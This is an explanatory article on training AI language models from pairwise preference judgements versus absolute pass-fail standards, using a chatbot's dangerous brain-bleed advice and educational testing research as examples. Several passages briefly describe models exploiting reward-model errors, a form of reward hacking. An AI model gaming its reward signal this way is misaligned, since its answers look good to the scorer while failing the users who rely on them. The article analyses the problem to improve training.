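# Absolute acceptability standards and relative rankings in training AI systems

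## Comparisons, ratings and pass marks

Developers usually train AI language models, in part, on judgements of which of two answers is better. These judgements don't show whether either answer is good enough to give to a user. An absolute acceptability standard sets out in advance the least an answer must do to be acceptable, whatever other answers are like. People who build and study AI models disagree about whether training and evaluation need such standards, and whether anyone can write and apply them reliably. Specialists in educational testing have had much the same argument since the 1960s.

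A medical case shows what is at stake. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and had most of them consult a chatbot about what to do. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the brain. One received the right advice, to seek emergency care. The other received advice to lie down in a dark room. According to the British health service, on the NHS's *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* page, the condition is a life-threatening emergency, and anyone with a sudden, extremely painful headache that does not go away should call 999. (The chatbots dated from 2024, so the case illustrates a kind of error and gives no rate for current models.)

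Suppose a model produces two answers to that message. Answer A advises the patient to lie down in a dark room, and answer B adds that they should see a family doctor next week if the headache persists. The patient could die by following either one. B is slightly less bad because it at least mentions seeing a doctor, so a judge who has to choose will pick it. The training data then record only that B was preferred to A. The record would have the same form if both answers had been sound and B had been only a little clearer about calling an ambulance.

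Some instructions to judges cover this situation but still require a choice. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which an AI judge is warned that both the question and the answers may be harmful, but must still pick the "more harmless" answer and may not decline. If the two are equally harmless, the judge should pick the more helpful one. If both are equally dangerous, that tie-break could well favour the more detailed answer.

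### How judgements train a model

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), traces it to Christiano and colleagues, who trained game-playing and robotic agents on pairwise human preferences in 2017, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who scaled it up to large language models with InstructGPT in 2022.

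Developers first train the model to imitate demonstration answers written by people. The model then produces candidate answers to many prompts, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, looks at them two at a time and picks the better one. Developers use these pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores each answer, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

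The reward model then guides the language model. In the optimisation step, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the model can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, derives what the ideal result would be for any given prompt:

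new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives only answers A and B to the headache message, equally often, that the reward model scores B two points above A, and that β is 1. After ideal training, B is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as A, and users receive it 88% of the time. The training has worked as intended, but the advice is still dangerous. If the starting model also sometimes answered "call 999", a reward model trained on many other comparisons might score that answer far above both, and most of the probability would move to it instead. How often that happens is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement depends on it.

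Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to choose among its answers. In best-of-N selection, the language model produces N candidate answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this needs no extra training and works with almost any model. The review adds that a larger N also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. In its plain form, best-of-N always returns an answer, so if all N answers tell the patient to lie down, the patient gets the one with the highest score.

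Some newer methods drop the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Zhao shows that this method follows from the same formula, so it uses the same relative information.

### What a judge can record

Comparisons became the standard signal largely because they are easy to give. As Zhao puts it, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate. A judge can also record other kinds of assessment, and each gives a different result for the headache answers.

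| Judgement | What the judge records | The two headache answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two answers is better | B over A |
| Rating | A number or grade for one answer | A gets 1 out of 5, B gets 2 |
| Pass/fail verdict | Acceptable or unacceptable | Both unacceptable |
| Rubric | A mark on each of several written criteria | Both fail "sends the user to emergency care"; B passes "mentions a doctor" |

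Ratings, pass/fail verdicts and rubric marks are absolute labels, meaning each applies to one answer by itself. They can train models too. Zhao describes Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method that uses "desirable" and "undesirable" labels instead of pairs. But a label on a single answer can still involve comparison. A judge who gives 2 out of 5 with no written standard may be grading against the other answers they saw that morning. A criterion-referenced label is stricter, since the judge checks the answer against a written standard.

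Rubrics are the most developed form of this. HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health, has a separate rubric for each conversation. Together the rubrics contain 48,562 separate criteria from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models.

Rubrics and comparisons produce different rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to write long research answers, describes how to calculate both. For the rubric reward, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores. For the pairwise reward, the judge compares all pairs of answers to the same query, with the instruction to "Select exactly 1 winner", and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Because every comparison has one winner and one loser, the pairwise rewards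 in any group average one half, so four dangerous answers get the same average reward as four excellent ones. Rubric scores can be low for all four dangerous answers, but a weighted average also lets an answer that never mentions an ambulance make up for the omission with marks for clarity and completeness. Designers have not settled on either method, and *MatrixReward* (2026) still describes the choice between them as consequential.

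The best evidence of how much danger comparisons leave unrecorded in practice comes from *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed both kinds of judgement on the same answers. More than 730 clinicians picked the better of two medical answers without knowing which models had produced them, and also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A score of −1 or below meant that the answer could mislead or do harm. In 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness ratings, the preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness than the rejected one only 4.0% of the time. But it scored no higher in 46.0% of them, so the two answers tied in about 42%. The vote alone does not show whether tied answers both scored +2 or both scored −2. The clinicians' most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, although the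 models did not all face the same questions.

Elhassan and colleagues do not count the pairs in which both answers failed, but their figures imply a minimum for one specialty. Of 1,226 answers about electrocardiograms (heart traces), 89.9% failed on harmlessness or accuracy. If every answer appeared in equally many pairs, both answers failed in at least about 80% of those pairs. This minimum depends on the 89.9% figure, and the paper reports much lower failure rates for individual models on electrocardiogram tasks, between 35% and 53%.

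Data collected for training show a similar pattern. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to review 2,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences. It flagged a mismatched preference in only 18 pairs (0.9%), but often found the preferred answers dishonest or potentially harmful. An AI reviewer can get both judgments wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the clinicians' ratings. The finding fits *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which describes pairs in which both answers are partly flawed and the chosen one is slightly better in some unstated respect.

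### The race and the driving test

Testing specialists distinguish between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores. A norm-referenced score shows how a test taker did relative to others. A race is judged this way, since the first runner to finish wins however slow the others are. A criterion-referenced score shows what the test taker can do, regardless of who else took the test. In the British driving test, for example, a candidate passes with no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous faults, according to the government's page *Driving test faults and your result*. All the candidates on a given day could therefore pass, or all could fail. The pass mark is also a conjunctive rule, which means that a candidate must meet every criterion, so perfect parking does not make up for a dangerous fault.

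The psychologist Robert Glaser brought the distinction to wide notice in a 1963 article. In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), the testing scholar James Popham traces the article's background partly to the Second World War, when Glaser tested trainee bomber crews by ranking them against earlier trainees. Ranking is a sensible way to fill a limited number of places. Later, Glaser worked on teaching materials so effective that nearly every student scored close to the top, so ranking the students meant very little. Glaser proposed measuring each student against a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, which would make the result "independent of reference to the performance of others".

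Strictly, the terms "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe how a score is interpreted, and the same test can support both interpretations. Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% correctly has mastered about 90% of the list, but may stand at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how everyone else did. Pairwise comparisons of AI answers can't support both interpretations, because a judge who only picks a winner never scores either answer against a standard.

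The word "criterion" has long caused confusion because many people take it to mean the pass mark. Most specialists settled on using it for the body of skill or conduct that a test covers. In the driving test, the criterion is driving, which the official guide *Car driving test* sets out area by area with examples of common faults. A performance standard describes in words the minimum that is good enough, such as "can drive safely without supervision". The cut score is the point on the scale where testers consider that standard met, here 15 driving faults. Lowering the limit to 12 would fail more people without changing the criterion, whereas adding motorway driving to the test would change it.

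In *Standards and Criteria*, Glass (1976) traced how the mix-up arose. Glaser's article was mostly about the continuum and used the language of minimum levels only once. In a popular 1962 handbook, Robert Mager told teachers to state the minimum acceptable performance for every objective. In 1969, Popham and T. R. Husek conflated the two ideas by defining a criterion as a performance standard. By 1976, four of the five papers at a conference session on criterion-referenced testing were about cut scores. In his ASCD article, Popham accepts part of the blame, though he finds Glaser's original essay more ambiguous than Glass did.

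A criterion can be useful without a cut score. Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980) reports that Hambleton and colleagues distinguished two uses of criterion-referenced tests: estimating how much of a domain a person has mastered, and deciding whether that is enough. Only the decision needs a cut score. A medical chatbot's rubric score of 70% is an estimate, and someone still has to decide whether 70% is enough. Even the estimate has advantages over a ranking. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues for criterion-referenced scales because the population of AI models is a volatile reference point. A model that beats most of its rivals this year may lose to most of them next year, even if its answers stay the same.

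For AI, one question is what information comparisons leave out, and whether a reward model can recover it from enough of them. Another is whether people or AI judges can set a fixed pass mark and apply it well enough to supply the missing information. A badly set or carelessly applied pass mark risks false acceptance, in which an unacceptable answer is approved.

People who work on these questions hold broadly three views. The first is that comparisons suffice, because a reward model trained on enough varied pairs will score acceptable answers above unacceptable ones. The second is that comparisons work only if the judge also has an outside option, which is the choice to reject every candidate answer. With that option, the judge of the two headache answers could have recorded that neither was acceptable. The third and most demanding view is that a judge must check each answer separately against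 written criteria, since even the decision to reject a whole set may depend on which answers were in it.

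## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about acceptability

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, which limits what comparisons can reveal. For a prompt x with candidate answers A and B, the formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73 and a three-point lead gives 0.95.

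Now add a number c(x) to the score of every answer to that prompt. It can be any number, and it can differ from prompt to prompt, as long as all the answers to one prompt get the same addition. The new gap is

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

so c(x) drops out and every preference probability stays the same.

Of the two dangerous answers to the headache message, judges prefer B 73% of the time if B scores 2 and A scores 1, and also if B scores −4 and A scores −5. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well, but a developer who treats zero as the pass mark would accept both answers under the first set and reject both under the second.

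More comparisons of the same kind don't help. If B wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap probably lies between about 0.6 and 1.5 points. A million comparisons would fix it to within about 0.005 of a point but still wouldn't help us choose between 2 and −4. Adding more candidate answers only adds more gaps. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, full rankings have the same limit. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point that if two reward functions produce the same preferences, no amount of preference data can tell them apart.

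A trained reward model still outputs a definite number for each answer, so something has to set the constant, often an accident of training or a convention. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combining several reward models, points out that taking the lowest or the median of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant for a prompt. Its remedy is a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This makes the models' scores comparable, but it doesn't establish a pass mark. If A and B were the only answers to the headache message, they would score about −0.5 and 0.5, and so would two excellent answers with the same gap between them.

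### Where the constant does no harm

According to Skalse and colleagues, this kind of ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Training a language model on the scores meets this condition.

Ideal training strikes the best balance between reward and the penalty for straying from the starting model, also called the reference model. At that point, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't gain anything. The quantity r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)] must therefore be the same for every answer y, where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's. Rearranging gives the full version of Zhao's formula:

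π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x) ÷ β), so the factor cancels. For example, when β is 1 and the reference model gives only A and B, equally often, the trained model gives B 73% of the time if B scores 2 and A scores 1. Scores of −4 for B and −5 for A lead to exactly the same model.

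Direct preference optimisation relies on this cancellation. An answer's implicit score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. In the same example, B rises from 50% to 73% and gets an implicit score of 0.38, while A falls to 27% and gets −0.62. B's score is positive because the model now gives B more often than it did before training, whether or not B is acceptable.

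Best-of-N selection doesn't need the constant either, since raising all N scores equally leaves the same answer on top. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) go further in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* and argue that a reward model used to pick good answers only needs to rank them correctly. The constant also cancels out in training methods that score each answer against the others in its group.

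### Where it matters

Other uses of a reward model compare a score with a fixed limit, or with scores from other prompts. Those uses fail the test.

| Use of the scores | What the result depends on | Effect of adding c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the best of N answers | Order of answers to one prompt | None |
| Training with a penalty for straying | Gaps between answers to one prompt | None |
| Withholding an answer | One score against a limit | Can reverse the decision |
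| Filtering training data | Scores from many prompts against one limit | Changes which answers stay |
| Finding the hardest prompts | Average scores of different prompts | Can reorder the prompts |
| Approving a model for release | Share of answers above a limit | Can turn a fail into a pass |

Filtering is probably where mistakes are easiest to make, because it looks routine. If a developer keeps every answer that scores above 1, the filter keeps dangerous answers to prompts with a high score constant and removes good answers to prompts with a low one. Release decisions based on win rates have a similar weakness, because a new model can beat the old one on 90% of prompts while both fall short of what users need.

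*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that an answer is correct. Uses such as safety gating, where a system blocks answers below some level, need a calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source inherits its ambiguity, so this layer needs information from another source. In practice, someone has to supply absolute labels. Even then, a single curve from score to probability works only if the constant is similar across prompts. Otherwise, a score of 2 could mean an excellent answer to one question and a dangerous answer to another.

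### The size of a difference

Comparisons can also fail to show how much better one answer is than another. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the difference from how often judges agree, but judges may agree almost unanimously about something trivial. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, contrast fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the better answer in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also have only one judgement per pair, so the rate of agreement on a pair can't be measured directly.

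Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model corrects a medical error worth 100 units, while a rival makes two improvements worth 0.2 each on other prompts. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method that uses only comparisons of answers can always find the best available model. They propose asking labellers how much they would pay to swap one answer for the other, and they collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, though it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data it was tested on. The amounts measure the gap between two answers more directly than choices do, but they don't show whether either answer is acceptable, since a labeller might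 pay a lot to replace one with the other and still consider both unfit to send.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) reaches a related result even with unlimited comparisons and judges who make no errors. In its example, a model can't tell three queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The numbers below fit that example.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
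|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 of 6 |

Standard training on comparisons would choose P, which wins most often, although R is worth more in total. If 0.4 were the lowest acceptable value, R would pass on every query and P would fail on the third. They prove that, for any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some objective on which the result falls well short of the best achievable. The possible shortfall grows with the number of separate capabilities the model has to choose among. This is a worst case, and they think it mostly affects robust reasoning, such as backtracking to check a step. They say learning from comparisons has worked well in areas including instruction-following and safety training.

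### Comparisons that reveal more

The proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, where nobody knows in advance how good either one is, so it does not establish that comparisons can never show an answer to be unacceptable.

Suppose judges also compare answers to different prompts, for example by deciding whether answer B served the headache patient better than another answer, D, served a user with a blocked nose. The gap now includes c(headache) − c(nose), so changing the constants leaves the comparison unchanged only if both change by the same amount. If enough comparisons link the prompts, directly or through a chain, only one constant remains undetermined for the whole dataset.

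Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. They prove that, under certain conditions and with enough comparisons, a reward model's scores approach the true scores, except for one constant added to all of them. They also expect judges to make fewer mistakes when the two answers come from different prompts, because a model's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality and therefore hard to judge. In one simple case with bell-shaped scores, judges label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and a tenfold increase in the variance of the scores raises that to 84.3%. Answers to different prompts tend to have larger gaps in score, provided that the scores for each prompt are spread symmetrically around a single peak.

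The links have to exist, however. *ResponseRank* (2025), which describes a method for learning how strongly judges prefer an answer, gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code. Such a dataset provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. Even when a judge does compare different tasks, such as medical advice and a poem, the judge may have to invent a common scale of quality, whereas the mathematics assumes that judges can perceive one across all tasks.

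If even one constant remains unknown, comparisons can't determine the pass mark. A dataset in which every answer is appalling could produce the same comparison results as one in which every answer is excellent. But developers no longer need a separate reference point for each prompt. If someone establishes that a single answer is just acceptable, its score can serve as the pass mark for the rest.

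Judges can also compare candidates directly with an answer of known standing. Suppose doctors have agreed on a brief reply to the headache message that is only just good enough. A judge compares each new candidate with that reply and fails any that is worse. The constant still cancels out of each comparison, but this no longer matters because the pass mark shifts with the scores. A fixed item that judges reuse as a reference is called an anchor. *ResponseRank* gives the formal version, in which fixing the value of one reference item determines the value of every other item from its distance to that item.

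With an anchor, extra comparisons become useful. A candidate one point below the anchor would still win 27% of single comparisons, and each of those wins would be a false acceptance. If nine judges compared the two independently and the majority decided, the rate would fall to about 7%. But an anchor can't correct a judge's idea of "better". A warm and thorough answer that never mentions an ambulance might beat a terse one that does. Somebody also has to make an absolute judgement that the anchor is acceptable.

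Developers sometimes include a refusal among the candidates, such as "I can't help with medical questions". If judges prefer the refusal to B, they have shown that B is worse than refusing. If they prefer B, they have shown only that B is better than refusing, which for a patient with a bleed on the brain is a low bar. A refusal works as an anchor only on prompts where refusing is itself known to be just acceptable. (An outside option is different, since a judge can use it to reject the refusal too.)

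So the strong claim holds when we compare candidates without knowing whether any of them is acceptable. Much training data is like this, since both answers in a pair usually come from the same language model.

### What preference learning recovers

Everything so far has assumed that judges' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, which they may not. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) drops this assumption. It shows that, whatever process produced the comparisons, the preference information in them is the probability of preferring one answer to another for a given prompt. The full set of these probabilities, which the paper calls the conditional preference distribution, does not include a pass mark.

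They then ask when scores can reproduce these probabilities. One sufficient condition is that, for a given prompt, the process that supplies winning answers is independent of the one that supplies losing answers. An answer's score is then

r(x, y) = log[p₊(y|x) ÷ p₋(y|x)]

where p₊ is how often the answer turns up among winners and p₋ how often it turns up among losers. This makes it clear what zero means under that convention: the answer is equally common in both groups. If B turns up among the winners twice as often as among the losers, it scores log 2, or about 0.69, and it can do so simply because its rivals are worse. The condition is likely to fail when someone makes the better answer by editing the worse one, which is a common way to build such data.

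*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes another way scores can fail. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by one point. No set of scores can fit these preferences, because the gaps around any closed loop must add up to zero and these add up to three. Scores can also mislead even when they fit perfectly. If judges with limited attention habitually favour concise answers or familiar formats, the reward model learns to reward those features as if they were quality.

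When no scores fit the comparisons exactly, training finds the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with about 131,000 comparisons, and the scores came close to the predicted approximation whether or not the data fitted the model. But the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data did not fit, compared with 2.8 when they did. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no scores fit exactly, the fitted scores also depend on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. This slightly weakens the case for anchors, since changing the other answers in the dataset could shift the gap between a candidate and the anchor.

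How well training recovers even the order of answers depends on the gaps between them and on how well the comparisons connect the answers that matter. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a broad set of instruction-following tasks. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself ordered 82.2% of the test pairs correctly. Models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety scored 74.0% and 74.8%, and the comparisons in those datasets were poorly connected to the test material. Another reward model determined the correct order for each test pair, so these percentages measure agreement with that model. They also measure only order, and a reward model could order every pair correctly even if its scores for each prompt were shifted by an arbitrary constant.

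### When single-answer labels reveal less

However, Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) prove in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* that neither absolute labels nor comparisons always contain more information than the other. In their setting, a statistician tries to find an unknown number that determines both where data points fall and how good each one is. A point counts as good if its likelihood exceeds a threshold.

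Suppose the points follow a bell curve and the unknown number is its centre. If the threshold is higher than the peak of the curve, every point is labelled "bad", and the labels add no information beyond the points themselves. Comparisons still help, because the better of two points is the one closer to the centre. If 3 is better than 5, the centre must lie below 4. Jourdan and Flammarion use a bell curve cut off at both ends to show that the labels are equally useless when the threshold is so low that every point passes.

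The reverse happens with the exponential distribution, whose curve is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. The smaller of two points is always likelier, whatever the unknown number is, so a statistician can predict every comparison and learns nothing from it. The cutoff between "good" and "bad" does depend on the unknown number, so pass/fail labels can narrow that number down to two candidates, and the statistician can then use the points themselves to tell which is right.

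These cases are idealised, with error-free labels and a known type of curve, but the one in which everything fails has a clear counterpart in AI. When a model is weak and the standard is strict, nearly every answer gets the same verdict, as happened with the electrocardiogram answers. Pass/fail labels then provide little information for training, while a comparison can still show which of two failures is closer to being useful. The same is true when the model is strong and the standard is lenient.

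Pass/fail labels can sometimes substitute for comparisons. When Jourdan and Flammarion assume that the statistician doesn't know the threshold, they pair every good point with every bad one and treat the good point as the winner. The unknown threshold cancels, just as c(x) does. A developer can do the same with any prompt that has at least one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, although this doesn't rank the answers within either group. Converting comparisons into pass/fail labels requires an anchor or some other absolute judgement.

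## The case for relying on comparisons

People who think comparisons suffice can accept that a ranking contains no pass mark. They argue that judges compare answers more reliably than they rate them, that training uses only the differences between answers, and that a developer who needs a pass mark can get one from a few reference answers. English examiners have tested much of this on real exam scripts.

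### Differences are easier to judge than levels

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Assessing extended writing* gives the example that most people struggle to rate the darkness of a shade of blue from 1 to 10, but find it much easier to pick the darker of two shades.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), worked out how to turn such choices into a scale. He supposed that a specimen of handwriting makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions form a bell curve around the most common one, and he called the width of the curve the discriminal dispersion. In a comparison, the specimen that makes the better impression at that moment wins. The further apart the two curves lie, the more consistently the same specimen wins, so the share of wins shows the distance between them:

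S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions. x₁₂ is the share of judgements favouring specimen 1, converted to standard deviations on a bell curve. The correlation r measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together. In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, the dispersions are equal and r is zero. If judges then prefer specimen 1 in 76% of comparisons, x₁₂ is 0.71 and the specimens lie one dispersion apart. The Bradley–Terry model also estimates positions from comparisons, using a slightly different curve.

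One advantage of comparisons is that they reduce the effect of a judge's mood. Thurstone points out that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens. This would raise the score in a rating, but much of it cancels out in a comparison. If r, the correlation between the variations in a judge's impressions of the two specimens, rises from 0 to 0.5, judges pick the better of the same two specimens 84% of the time instead of 76%. (He also describes an opposite effect, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, but he expected it to be slight for material as complex as handwriting.) He also made clear that the scale's origin is arbitrary, since the user picks one specimen and calls its position zero.

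*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) makes the bolder claim that people who seem to be judging levels are really making comparisons. In the task it studies, people hear tones one at a time and name each by its place in a set, say from 1 to 10. They do this badly even when they can easily tell neighbouring tones apart. In earlier experiments on pitch, listeners conveyed at most 1.6 to 2.3 bits of information, the equivalent of naming three to five tones perfectly. The 119 people in the paper's first experiment managed 1.3 to 1.5 bits, and doubling the spacing between the tones hardly helped.

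They propose that listeners, lacking a stable memory of each pitch, judge how far the new tone is from the last one and add that to the last tone's correct number, which the experimenter has just revealed. If the last tone was a 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the listener says 6. Listeners were good at judging the change, getting its direction wrong in only 1.2% of responses. In a second experiment, with 19 students, the researchers sometimes revealed a number that was off by one. When it was one too high, the next answer rose by 0.57 on average, whether or not the student's previous answer had been right.

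If this is how people rate AI answers, a score of 2 out of 5 depends partly on the answer the rater saw just before. Raters also seldom learn the correct score for the last item, and the model predicts that without such feedback, listeners' responses would convey 0.7 bits of information instead of 1.2, and each response would depend much more on the previous one. A pairwise comparison at least makes the reference point explicit.

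Psychologists dispute the explanation. For *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016) asked people to report how much each line differed in length from the one before. Participants did poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern from those in absolute identification. Guest and colleagues conclude that people more likely compare each item with remembered examples. In the earlier *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, Stewart replied to critics who had found that people are more accurate after a large jump. He showed that the model predicts this effect but underestimates its size.

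The dispute matters here because a judge who can remember examples can also carry a standard from one item to the next. Tones are also an extreme case, because they differ only in pitch. A judge doesn't need a scale to check whether a reply tells a patient to call 999. *Comparative Judgement*, from the exam board AQA, also reports a complaint that the method's supporters usually cite only two psychologists, Thurstone and Donald Laming, for the claim that comparing is easier.

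### Better candidates instead of lower scores

A constant added to every answer's score cancels out in training, so marking every answer as bad would not change what the model learns from the scores. Some reinforcement-learning methods reward an answer only for its rank among the candidates. On this view, the best remedy for a set of bad answers is to add a good one, because its win shows the model what to do as well as what to avoid, while a verdict of "both unacceptable" shows only what to avoid.

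Suppose the model tells the headache patient to call 999 in 5% of its answers. A set of four candidates then has a 19% chance of including at least one such answer, and a set of 32 has an 81% chance. If judges consistently prefer such answers, the reward model might score them three points above the rest. With β at 1, ideal training then raises their share from 5% to 51%. In the next round, even a set of four has a 94% chance of including one. Developers can speed this up by adding answers from doctors or from a stronger model.

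So the "all bad" case may be a temporary problem that training removes. This depends on a good answer turning up and on judges recognising it.

### How schools turn comparisons into a scale

Schools and exam boards have used comparisons to assess essays on a large scale, a method teachers call comparative judgement. The company No More Marking reports in *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales* that it began with five schools and 256 pupils in 2016 and has since assessed more than 2 million pieces of writing.

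Organisers first scan the scripts and hide any names and marks. Software then shows pairs of scripts to judges, who are usually teachers or examiners. For each pair, a judge picks the script that is better overall, without awarding marks. Every script is compared with several other scripts, usually by different judges, so that chains of comparisons connect the whole set. The software then fits a model such as Bradley–Terry to all the decisions and gives each script a score.

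To find out how far they can trust the scores, researchers usually calculate the scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average error variance) ÷ variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.75, so three-quarters of the variance reflects real differences between scripts. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per script are generally enough. They recommend a minimum reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, one of the highest published figures.

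That figure is probably too high. Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, in which the software uses earlier results to match scripts of similar quality. This saves effort, because comparing a brilliant script with a hopeless one reveals little. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability estimate. They obtained values above 0.8 from random data, which is high enough to meet the minimum that Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

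The likely reason is that early luck doesn't get corrected. A mediocre script that happens to win its first few comparisons moves up the scale, and the software then pairs it mostly with other scripts near the top, so judges seldom compare it with the middling scripts that would show it is one of them. Chance differences like this spread the scores out, and the reliability formula includes the extra spread as if it reflected real differences between scripts. If the variance grew from 4 to 10 while the estimated error variance stayed at 1, reliability would rise from 0.75 to 0.9 even though the judges were no more accurate. A developer who uses current reward scores to choose which answers to compare could run into the same problem.

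According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), the criticism led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive and No More Marking to stop investigating an adaptive system of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* recounts the dispute and describes the revised algorithm that the software's developers produced in response.

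The method also does well in tests that don't rely on this statistic. Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* reports a study by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, in which paired comparison matched the predictive accuracy of double marking and took significantly less time. Tes' *1 in 3 primary statutory writing grades are 'wrong'* (2020) describes a study of 349 pupils in which comparative judgement agreed with a senior moderator more closely than official teacher assessment did. The moderator had graded each piece of writing, so the benchmark was one person's absolute judgement.

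*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* suggests that the advantage may come from the number of judgements rather than from comparing. A script that appears in ten comparisons may have had ten readers, while an ordinary exam script usually has one marker. Averaging ten separate marks would also cancel out a good deal of error. For the same reason, a fair test on AI data would give both methods the same number of judges or the same amount of their time.

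### From a ranking to a grade

A reliable scale still has an arbitrary zero. When No More Marking assesses mock exams, it first judges each school separately. On a 40-mark question, every school's marks then run from 0 to 40, however strong or weak its pupils are. The company then takes 20% of the scripts from each school and has judges compare them with one another. On the combined scale, one school's marks might run from 4 to 39. The shared scripts act as anchors between schools. (Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, has a related problem, because its scale can drift as models come and go.)

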